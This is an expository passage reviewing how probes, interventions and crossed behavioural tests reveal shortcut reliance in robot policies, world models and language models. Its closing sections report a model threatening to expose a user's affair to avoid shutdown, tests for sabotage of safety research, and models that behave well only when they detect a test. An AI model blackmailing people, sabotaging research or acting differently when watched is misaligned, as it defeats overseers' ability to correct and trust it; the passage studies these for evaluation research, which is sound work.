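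The title claims more than the results support. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so what the probe decodes does affect the model. But the features most closely aligned with the probe are not necessarily the ones that matter. Intervening on only 16 features, chosen by how active they were as well as by their alignment, flipped 17.6%.

The flips also didn't make the model more honest. Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features apparently supported the answer "True" whether or not it was correct. Switching off more features didn't always flip more answers. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 features switched off and fell to 10% with 126, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way. These results all come from one layer of one model.

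### Can the angle between two probes replace an intervention?

Interventions take work, and it would be convenient if the probes themselves revealed whether a model relies on a shortcut. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes such a measure. It uses one probe for the intended feature, with weights w_c, and one for the cue, with weights w_s, and computes

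|cos(w_c, w_s)|,

which is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The idea is that a cue does harm when its direction overlaps with the direction of the task.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a cue in 99% of the training examples. When the cue was capital letters for negative reviews, the overlap was 0.28 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.23 in Gemma 3 1B, and accuracy fell steeply on reviews without the cue. When the cue was a label such as "Speaker 1:", probes could decode it almost perfectly, but the overlap was below 0.01. Singh treats this cue as largely harmless.

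Llama's results don't fit that reading well. Its accuracy was 14.0 points lower without the speaker labels, despite an overlap of only 0.007. That gap was nearly as large as the 15.0-point gap for a third cue, word overlap between two sentences, which Singh counts as harmful. In runs with fewer training examples, the gap for speaker labels was about 30 points, twice that for word overlap. Some of the gap may arise because inputs without a label were unfamiliar, since the test removed the cue instead of crossing it.

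The overlap measure can't work in general, because it gives the same value for policies A and B. In both, probes fitted on all four cells have weights (1, 0) for the instruction and (0, 1) for the background. These weights are at right angles, so the overlap is zero, although only A follows the background in crossed episodes.

Singh also trained models with a penalty on the overlap, and accuracy without the shortcut rose for capital letters and word overlap but not for speaker labels. This suggests the measure may be useful as a warning during training. However, the experiment should be repeated, because all four improvements, across two models and two tasks, were exactly 10.0 points, which is a strange coincidence.

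### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius r around the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though both coordinates came from natural activations. They also found unnatural activations after three common procedures, including sparse autoencoder reconstruction.

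This is harmless if the later layers ignore the unnatural part. It is a problem if the edit activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, since the output may then change as predicted, but for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to test whether researchers would notice. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before.

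Interventions found by training turned out to be vulnerable to planted pathways. In distributed alignment search, researchers use training to find a direction that, when swapped, produces the answer they expect. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathway, for three of the four kinds tested. Measuring how far the edited activations were from natural ones did not expose these cases. On this task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine edits were.

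The results were better in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later neurons being outside their normal range. The exception was a restricted form of alignment search in Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on a grammar task. When Liu and Chen tested the check on the planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the successes that went through visibly abnormal neurons, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore evidence against the first kind of wrong mechanism, but little evidence against the second.

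### An intervention is scored by what the network does

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers judged an edit by its effect on behaviour, such as the mouse's next move or the word BERT predicted. An intervention is therefore also a behavioural test, but one that changes the activations instead of the input, and its result holds for the inputs tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, likewise defines what successful patching establishes as causal relevance for one behaviour on the tested distribution. It recommends combining several interventions and repeating them on new examples.

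The effect of an intervention can depend on the inputs. Replacing the instruction never changes policy A's mat in the four cells of the table, but the same edit changes it every time in front of a grey wall, where A follows the instruction. The difference was smaller in BERT. Removing information about where phrases end didn't hurt its predictions when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. When the word was hidden, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than when random directions were removed.

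The edits at the start of this section seemed to show how A and B would behave in a crossed episode without anyone running one. This worked because we knew a crossed episode would produce exactly the activations (−1, 1). For a real robot, researchers would have to compare the edited activations with those from actual episodes of "left" with a white background. Collecting those activations requires putting the robot in that situation, so researchers might as well let it finish and see which mat it chooses.

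## What do the two methods say about the same policy?

Several teams have run both a behavioural test and a probe on the same policy, and the results often conflict. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues asked four robot policies for a different visible object in a familiar scene. The policies went for the scene's original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, although linear probes accurately recovered the requested object from the activations. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robot told to put the peach rather than the pear on the plate reached for the pear in all ten episodes.

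In these cases the behavioural test corrects the impression a probe alone would give. Comparing the two methods is more informative when researchers change how a policy learns and then look at both its behaviour and its activations.

### Scrubbing the cue during training

Gerigk and colleagues did this with the two-camera setup of Xing and colleagues. Each of two LIBERO tasks has its own camera viewpoint in training, and the crossed test swaps the viewpoints. The researchers trained several policies normally, then trained new copies with a method they call task scrubbing, which is meant to make the policy rely on the instruction.

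A vision-language-action model first turns its camera images into vectors called visual tokens. Task scrubbing averages these tokens and passes the average to a small classifier, which predicts which task the images come from. The classifier doesn't receive the instruction, so it has to use something visible, and the viewpoint is the easiest thing to use. The training loss is

L = L_action + w L_task,

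where L_action is the error in the imitated actions, L_task is the classifier's error, and w is a weight. The classifier learns to reduce L_task. Before its gradient reaches the visual part of the policy, however, a gradient-reversal layer flips the sign, so the visual part learns to increase L_task. Each training step therefore improves the classifier and also changes the visual tokens in a way that makes its job harder.

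The table gives averages over three seeds for the largest difference in viewpoint.

| Policy | Success on crossed inputs, ordinary → scrubbed | Shortcut rate, ordinary → scrubbed | Success on matched inputs, ordinary → scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

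The probe results depend on when the researchers fitted the probe. During training, the accuracy of both the classifier and a separate probe that had no influence on the policy fell to chance or below. Linear probes fitted after training could still consistently decode the task from the images, so the low accuracy during training does not show that the visual tokens had lost the cue.

Gerigk and colleagues attribute this to scrubbing, which keeps changing how the visual tokens represent the cue without deleting it. A classifier trained alongside the policy always lags behind these changes, whereas a new probe trained on the finished network has a fixed representation to learn. The part of the policy that computes actions also struggles to keep up with the changes, so it learns to use the instruction, which is more stable.

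Probes run after training showed that π0 still encoded the cue, but the crossed test showed that the policy had stopped following it. A researcher who probed only during training could have concluded that the cue was gone, and one who probed only afterwards could have concluded that scrubbing had failed.

The crossed test also showed differences that an average would hide. As in the left/right task, SmolVLA had no shortcut to remove, yet its failure rate in crossed episodes fell from 90% before scrubbing to 27% afterwards. Scrubbing worked in two of the three π0.5 networks, but the third still had a shortcut rate of about 90%.

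Scrubbing also worked on the left/right task with coloured backgrounds, where it reduced π0's shortcut rate from 100% to zero and raised its success rate in crossed trials from zero to 62%. On a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or right, one variant of SmolVLA went from following the cue in every crossed trial to following the instruction in all of them. That result comes from one trained network per condition.

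These numbers are probably somewhat optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues tuned the method on the same kind of test they used to evaluate it. For each policy and simulated task, they looked for a value of w that lowered the shortcut rate and raised crossed success in one seed. Someone without crossed episodes could not have tuned w this way.

### Internal measures closer to the action

Gerigk and colleagues also wanted to estimate how prone a policy is to shortcuts without running the robot. They take the first camera image of a training episode, pair it with the other task's instruction, and record h, the average of the last-layer activations from which the policy computes its action. They compare h with two averages from matched inputs: c_task, for inputs with the same instruction, and c_cue, for inputs with the same cue. The action margin is

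m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of activations. It is 1 if h coincides with the cue's average and −1 if it coincides with the task's average.

Policies A and B help explain why this measure can succeed where a probe fails. Take the instruction "right" with a brown background. If we measure h where the activations are still (T, Z), it is (1, −1) for both policies. This is equally far from the matched averages (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so both margins are zero. If we measure h after the weights have combined T and Z, A's value is −0.6. That is 1.6 from the task's average of 1 and 0.4 from the cue's average of −1, which gives a margin of (1.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. B's margin is −0.6. The margin distinguishes the policies only when we measure it close enough to the action that the weights have already been applied.

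Across 21 combinations of seven models and three viewpoint differences, the action margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate (Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely). Without ties, this would mean that the combination with the higher margin also had the higher shortcut rate in more than nine out of ten pairs. Several of the seven models are variants of SmolVLA, so the 21 results are not independent. Validating the margin also required the crossed tests. Because the margin tracks the shortcut rate and not success, it would be a poor warning that SmolVLA fails in nine out of ten crossed episodes.

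To find where the cue starts to affect the policy, the researchers blocked the action part of the network from attending to the image, one layer at a time, and recorded how the margin changed. In the early layers, the image generally pushed the activations towards the cue. In SmolVLA, the instruction then pushed them back in later layers. In the policies most prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction. All of these policies had trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether a policy took the shortcut.

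A second measure, language share, compares the influence of the instruction with that of the cue:

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|).

S_L is how far h moves along the line between the two matched averages when the researchers swap the instruction and keep the image, and S_V is how far it moves when they swap the cue and keep the instruction. For policy A, swapping the instruction moves h by 0.4 and swapping the background moves it by 1.6, so the language share, S_L / (S_L + S_V), is 0.2. For policy B, the language share is 0.8.

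Scrubbing raised the language share sharply during training. Gerigk and colleagues then tried to get the same effect more directly by penalising the policy for attending to the image when it computes actions. This raised the language share above 90% in every policy they tested. In a robot as simple as A or B, a share above 50% is enough to make the robot follow the instruction every time. The penalty worked for the SmolVLA variants, but π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68% and succeeded in only 3% of crossed episodes, and π0.5 had a shortcut rate of 79%.

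The crossed test again changed the conclusion, this time one drawn from a measure designed specifically to detect whether language controls the action. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the amount of attention is an incomplete measure of how information flows. Two features of the formula could also explain the disagreement. It uses absolute values, so an instruction that pushes the activations the wrong way counts as much as one that pushes them the right way. It also uses only the first image of each episode, and a policy could start to follow the cue later.

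### Removing the cue from the representation

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces DILL, a method meant to keep the cue out of the activations that determine the action. DILL first trains two encoders on robot videos. The first learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under different viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting. The second learns to give similar outputs for different clips under the same visual conditions. An extra loss discourages the two outputs from carrying the same information.

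The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few frames. It also learns a representation of the present that shares as little as possible with the second encoder's output. The action part of the network receives only the prediction and this representation.

Linear probes on this input to the action part identified visual conditions, such as viewpoint and lighting, with 64.4% accuracy for an ordinary policy and 25.4% for DILL. Guessing would give 21.7%.

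Kim and colleagues ran the crossed test on a physical robot arm that had to point at a cup or place a die. In training, instructions that named a red target always came with a camera on the left, and those that named a blue one with a camera on the right. The test swapped the cameras. The ordinary policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and went for the other target in 47.2%. DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% and never went for the other target. In a simulated version with ten LIBERO tasks, DILL raised success on the crossed test from zero to 58% and cut the shortcut rate from 73% to 5%.

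Two simpler methods failed in the simulated test. An ordinary policy trained on the same varied videos had 2% success and a shortcut rate of 69%. A policy trained to predict ordinary video features of the future had 0% success and a shortcut rate of 65%. More varied data and predicting the future were therefore not enough by themselves. Predicting the future was also unnecessary, since a version of DILL that did not learn to do it reached 62% crossed success with a shortcut rate of 3%, though it succeeded less often than full DILL on matched inputs (50% against 66%). On the physical robot, a version that learned to match the first encoder's output for the present instead of the future followed the instruction in 83.3% of crossed trials and never went for the other target. The versions that worked all learned from the two encoders, which separate what happens in a clip from how it looks.

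The two methods agree about DILL, and the probes support a plausible account of why it works. But the probes would not have been enough without the crossed test, because a robot that always pointed at the red cup would not need the viewpoint either.

Scrubbing and DILL both removed π0-style shortcuts, but the cue remained decodable after scrubbing. Making a cue less decodable is therefore one way, but not the only way, to stop a policy from following it. The comparison is limited because Gerigk and colleagues probed the image part of the network, while Kim and colleagues probed the input to the action part. In a scrubbed policy, the viewpoint could be easy to decode from the image part but hard to decode from the input to the action part. The comparison does show that a policy can be robust while keeping the cue in its visual representation.

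Keeping background information in a policy's internal representation can be useful. Kim and colleagues note that a background may be a misleading cue in one setting and part of the task in another. For example, a robot that had lost all information about the wall behind the table could not later learn to sort cubes by the wall's colour.

On LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instructions reduced DILL's success from 81.6% to 2.9%. Neither its probes nor its crossed test was designed to find this weakness. Kim and colleagues attribute it to poor generalization to new instructions, which their method does not address.

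Probes for the intended feature may be a little more informative about behaviour than probes for the cue. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) examines two versions of a world action model, a robot policy that also learns how scenes change over time. Researchers ran 36 instructions 20 times each on both versions. The models tended to succeed more often on instructions whose target a probe could decode more accurately from the first camera frame. The paper calls this a correlation and doesn't claim that the policy uses what the probe finds. An object that stands out may simply be easier both to decode and to grasp.

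### Taxi routes and detours

The contrast between the two methods is older than these robot studies. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride listed an origin and a destination, then a compass direction for each turn. The model had to predict the next direction. They tested whether the model had worked out a map without being given one.

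One model was trained only on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Both did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time from the first model and 99% from the second, compared with 10% from an untrained network.

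Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The first model's training data contained only shortest routes, so the model could rely on that regularity without knowing how the streets connect elsewhere. Detours break that regularity. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

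| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The fall at 1% is worse than it looks, because only about a third of routes would have even one detour at that rate. This estimate assumes a little under 40 turns per route, the average for the shortest routes in the training data. When each detour was the legal turn the model ranked lowest, instead of a random one, 34% of routes failed at the 1% rate. A single detour of this kind therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that had one.

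The probe showed that the model's activations contained the taxi's position on ordinary rides, but not that the model could continue from any position. The detours changed the conclusion and revealed a difference between two models that looked almost equally good on legal turns.

A probe can't show which of several decodable descriptions of a situation a model uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested what a model learns when trained further, in a follow-up called *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* For the board game Othello, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a trained model on a small sample of games labelled this way. They repeated this with many sets of labels.

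A model that generalizes by board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should not consistently give the same label to games that reach different boards. Each tendency is scored on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second. The same architecture without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not given the trained model a tendency to generalize by board. The trained model's predictions were more alike for different boards that allowed the same next moves than for boards that allowed different ones, which suggests that it grouped boards partly by their legal moves.

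The contrast was even sharper for a model trained on planetary orbits, which predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, then fitted formulas to its predictions. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

Fine-tuning changes the network, however, so these tests measure how a model adapts to a new task. A model might use the board when it chooses a move but rely on something else when it learns arbitrary labels from a few examples.

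Examining the taxi model's internal representations changed the diagnosis again. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the model trained on random walks and found that they could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they replaced the internal signal for the taxi's position in 200 scenes with the signal for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of scenes, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position, compared with 8% when they used signals for random intersections.

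So this model had a good internal map and used it. Beckmann and colleagues attribute its failures to losing track of the taxi's position. Repeated detours left the taxi far from its destination after many turns, a situation that made up 32.3% of the detour test but only 0.4% of ordinary rides. The signal for the true position then weakened, and signals for other intersections could lead to a turn that was legal at those intersections but not at the taxi's. The model represented intersections with the same legal turns similarly, much as the Othello models seemed to group boards, but this often made such confusions harmless.

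When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every turn, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but most of the failures remained. The experiment also required someone outside the model to supply the true position.

For the model trained on shortest routes, the decoding results agreed with the detour results. Only 12.7% of intersections were reliably decodable, whereas the 2024 probe was right 91% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the newer decoder compares activations with an average for each intersection, which is a simpler method than a trained probe. Its score also weights all intersections equally, regardless of how often they are visited. Still, the gap shows how much a claim that a model "knows where it is" can depend on the decoder.

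The behavioural test correctly showed that both models were unreliable under frequent detours, but it could not show why. One lacked a dependable map, while the other had a map but lost track of its position. Here, the internal analysis distinguished these faults, which need different repairs.

### A mistaken map or a wrong goal

The same question arises when an agent makes a bad move, because it may have the wrong goal or be wrong about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a small grid as text, with walls, its own position and a goal square, and moved one step at a time.

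Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance. This is evidence against simple shortcuts such as always heading for a particular corner. But when the grid contained a key and no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference between the paths.

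The key resembles the ones that Langosco and colleagues' agents collected in Keys and Chests, but the researchers had not trained this model on the grids. They suspect it had learned from games in its training data to associate keys with progress. Nobody has tested that explanation by changing the data.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason about a move. A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but often missed walls.

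The researchers used these maps to reinterpret the model's mistakes. For every move, they worked out which options would be best on the true grid and which on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were among the best on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on grid size and wall density.

If the decoded map is what the model acts on, more than half of its mistakes came from a faulty map of the grid rather than from pursuing a different goal. Behaviour alone could not have distinguished these causes, because a step away from the goal looks the same in both cases. Better perception or memory would help an agent with a faulty map, but might make an agent with the wrong goal more harmful.

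The evidence that the model acts on this map is still weak. Some of its moves would match the map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid. Comparing the moves with a map decoded from a different grid would give a baseline. Averaged over grid sizes, the model's moves were also optimal more often on the true grid (86.9%) than on the decoded map (82.5%). We would expect the reverse if the decoded map accurately recorded the model's beliefs.

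Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, so the score would rise even if the extra positions were meaningless.

There is also no clear evidence that the decoded maps cause the model's choices. In preliminary experiments, the researchers patched in activations from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. This changed the model's choice only when they patched all layers at once, at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions used for decoding the maps had no effect. The model can look back at the text of the grid while it reasons, so its choice need not depend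 on the map that the probe recovered beforehand.

The decoded maps don't yet explain the detours to the key either, because they come from grids that had no key. Decoding a map during a detour could help. If the map showed the goal where the key was, the model would probably have mistaken the key for the goal. If it showed the goal in the right place, attraction to the key itself would be a more likely explanation than a mistake about the goal's position.

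## What does passing such a test leave open, and can decoding fill the gap?

Policies failed most of the tests described so far, and failures are easier to interpret than passes. If changing only the background reliably changes which mat the left/right robot chooses, the background can control that choice, at least under those conditions, even if the robot passes many later tests.

Suppose the robot follows the instruction in every crossed episode. The researchers then know that the brown and white backgrounds did not override the instruction in this room. But the robot might still follow a lamp that stood on the left in every "left" episode, in both training and the test. It might also follow the background in dim light, which nobody tried. A robot with either shortcut would pass the test, and so would one that always follows the instruction.

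### How much a run of successes proves

Let p be the robot's true failure rate in crossed episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 20 episodes, the upper limit on the failure rate is 14%, and with none in 300 episodes it is 1%. To lower the limit to one in a million, a team would need about three million episodes without a failure.

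Test episodes are often less independent than they look. If a team runs 100 episodes in each of three rooms, and failure depends on some feature of the room, the effective sample size is three, not 300. Even if the robot passes every episode, it could still fail in up to 63% of rooms, at 95% confidence.

The bound also holds only for situations drawn in the same way as the test episodes. If the robot always fails in dim light, and one test episode in 1,000 is dim, its failure rate on the test distribution is 0.1%, and 300 episodes have a 74% chance of showing no failure. In a warehouse that is dim half the time, the same robot fails in half its episodes. More generally, if no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. Here k is 500, so a 1% bound in the test becomes a 500% bound in use, which rules nothing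 out. If a situation that occurs in use never occurs in the test, no value of k is large enough.

Tests of real models leave gaps like this. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage. But two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, often refused to take part in the research, and a refusal doesn't show what the model would have done otherwise. UK AISI, the government institute behind the study, adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success. If the scenarios never offered such an opportunity, repeating them would not reveal that behaviour.

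### What robustness to every shift would imply

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a precise version of the claim that a policy must understand its environment if it passes enough varied tests. Whether such a policy will also pass the next test is a separate question.

Their agent makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some variables in the environment. They assume that the decision doesn't affect those variables, and that the best policy changes with the distribution of the environment's variables. The environment then shifts. A basic shift changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it at one value or moving it by a constant amount. Random mixtures of such changes also count as shifts. The agent knows which shift has occurred before it decides.

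For almost all tasks of this kind, an observer who knows the agent's optimal policy under every one of these shifts can work out the full causal model of everything that influences the utility, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are tasks in which a variable's influence on the expected utility exactly cancels out. The theorem also extends to agents that are not optimal. If an agent's regret (the difference between the best achievable expected utility and its own) is at most δ under every shift, the observer can recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

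The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose an agent guesses whether a hidden switch is on and earns 1 for a correct guess. The switch is on with probability r, which is more than ½ but unknown to the observer. The observer forces the switch off in a share q of the rounds and tells the agent the value of q. The switch is then on with probability (1 − q)r, and an optimal agent guesses "on" as long as this exceeds ½. If the guess changes at q = 0.375, then 0.625r = ½, so r is 0.8.

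The theorem requires the agent to do well under shifts in every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe, which is far more than any real test could establish. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove this. Their theorems also exclude tasks, such as moving a cube, in which the decision changes the things that matter. They expect the result to extend to these tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work on that case.

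The theorem is of limited help to someone looking for shortcuts, because an agent with low regret under every shift has already passed every crossed test that those shifts can produce. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a probe would find the causal model, because the observer reconstructs it from the agent's choices, not from any layer's activations. A good causal model doesn't determine the agent's goal either. Richens and Everitt prove that the same model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on its variables, so a robot could use a perfect model of the room to reach the wrong mat.

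### What limited behaviour leaves undetermined

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the more realistic case of an agent that an observer has seen in only one environment. Their assumptions still favour the observer. The agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to its own internal model, and the observer can measure that utility. The agent is also "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues ask whether the observer can rule out any decision after the environment changes.

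In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure, Z. In training, 40% of patients have Z = 1. The AI then treats patients who take a second drug that always sets Z to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that make identical predictions for the training patients and differ only about what setting Z to 1 would do for the other 60%. The table gives the share of good outcomes that each model predicts for the new patients.

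| Internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The observer can't tell from the training patients which model the AI has, and so can't predict its choice.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision d*. When the utility Y is either 0 or 1 and the agent observes nothing before it decides, the condition is that some other decision d satisfies

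P(Y = 1, Z = z | d) + P(Y = 0, Z = z | d*) > 1,

where z is the value that the change imposes. In the medical example, the sum is 0.6 for ruling out treatment 0 and 0.2 for ruling out treatment 1. Neither probability can be larger than the share of training cases with Z = z. If that share is half or less whatever the agent decides, the observer can't rule out anything.

The left/right robot sees an instruction before it acts, so the theorem's general form applies, which requires a certain difference to be greater than zero. For the instruction "left" with a white background, the difference is −1, the lowest possible value, because that combination never occurs in training. (Strictly, the theorem requires every combination to have nonzero probability, so this treats the missing combination as the limit of an increasingly rare one.) The robot's behaviour in training therefore gives no information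 about where it will put the cube in this case, even to an observer who knows that it understands its training episodes perfectly.

Data from more environments let an observer predict the agent's decisions more precisely, just as adding conditions makes a test more informative. But if the agent learns that something has changed and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data. The same holds if the agent's utility may differ from the measured one in unknown ways. A policy with a shortcut behaves as if it had such a utility.

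Knowing something about how the two utilities are related helps a little. Suppose the medical AI has its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure is good. Treatment 1 could then be worse than treatment 0 by up to 0.64 in the AI's estimation, compared with 0.4 when the two measures were identical. A limit of 1 would mean no information.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can infer a goal objectively from behaviour, however much of it they observe. They criticise MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which a mouse has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its moves. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so random wandering fits the hypothesis as well as any behaviour could. The measure is zero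 for a mouse that wanders randomly there, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that no behaviour can score higher in that maze.

Their more serious objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that always runs to the cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can always add another condition to the description. The CoinRun experiments had this problem too, since moving the coin could not distinguish the goal of reaching the wall from the goal of moving right.

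Rajcic and Søgaard make the same objection to methods that look inside the network. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed models from their activations, using models trained with one kind of loss function as examples of goal-directedness. The classifier can only be as good as that choice of examples, and it can't distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one either.

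An engineer can accept all this and still rely on crossed tests, because a shortcut rate of 75% describes only how the robot behaves with the mats. The objection matters when someone infers the robot's goal from such a rate, then uses that supposed goal to predict what the robot will do in untested conditions.

### Looking for cues that nobody listed

A pass covers only the cues that researchers tried, so they can make it more informative by searching for others. One method is to search for environments with high regret, which is the gap between the policy's result and the best achievable one. A program generates many scenes, runs the policy in each, and measures the regret. This works better than searching for failures because some scenes are impossible. For example, no policy can move a cube that is stuck to the table, so the regret in that scene is zero. For a CoinRun agent, the program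 could vary the layout of the level and the position of the coin, and it would find high regret wherever the agent could have reached the coin but ran past it.

If regret changes gradually from one scene to the next, the program can keep the worst scenes, alter them slightly and repeat. But if only one scene in 1,000 causes a failure and regret is no higher in similar scenes, the search is no better than random testing. The program also needs an estimate of the best achievable result, perhaps from a second policy trained on that scene. It can't find a cue that its generator never varies. For example, if every generated "left" scene has a lamp on the left, the search won't reveal that a robot is following the lamp. When the search does find a failure, it doesn't identify the cue responsible, so researchers still have to change the scene's properties one by one until the failure disappears.

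People can run such a search by hand. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 had access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down, and it threatened to reveal the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had tried repeatedly to produce this result. When a model tried to email the chief executive instead, for example, they added that he was on a plane. A failure found this way proves that the model can behave like that, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the model would do so in ordinary use. UK AISI sees automated searches that keep the scenarios realistic as a key next step for its own tests.

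A second method generates many matched pairs by copying an episode in which the policy succeeded and changing one property in each copy. If there are 20 properties with two values each, this takes only 20 copies. But a cue may matter only in combination with another, and there are 190 pairs of properties and more than a million combinations of values in total. Researchers can test a random sample of these combinations, but they might miss the one that matters.

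Researchers can use activations to decide which properties to test. They can decode many properties from the layers near the action, select those that accompanied the intended feature in training, and build a crossed test for each. Sparse autoencoders could suggest properties that nobody had thought to label. Hu and colleagues point out, however, that a network's activity can be broken down into features in more than one way, and that separately trained autoencoders can find different ones. A policy can't use a cue that is missing from its activations, but a probe's failure to find a cue doesn't show that it is missing.

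Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these methods are better at raising suspicion of a shortcut than at identifying the cue involved. Image maps did not reveal the Pong agents' reliance on the enemy's paddle, and von Klinski and colleagues could not identify the cue that one of the lie detectors they tested relied on.

### When the test itself is the cue

Language models can detect signs that they are in a test, such as placeholder names or an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that behaves well when it detects such signs and badly otherwise will pass every test that contains them. To catch such a model, researchers would need a test that doesn't look like one. Souly and colleagues came fairly close, since their models could not reliably distinguish the test from real deployment data.

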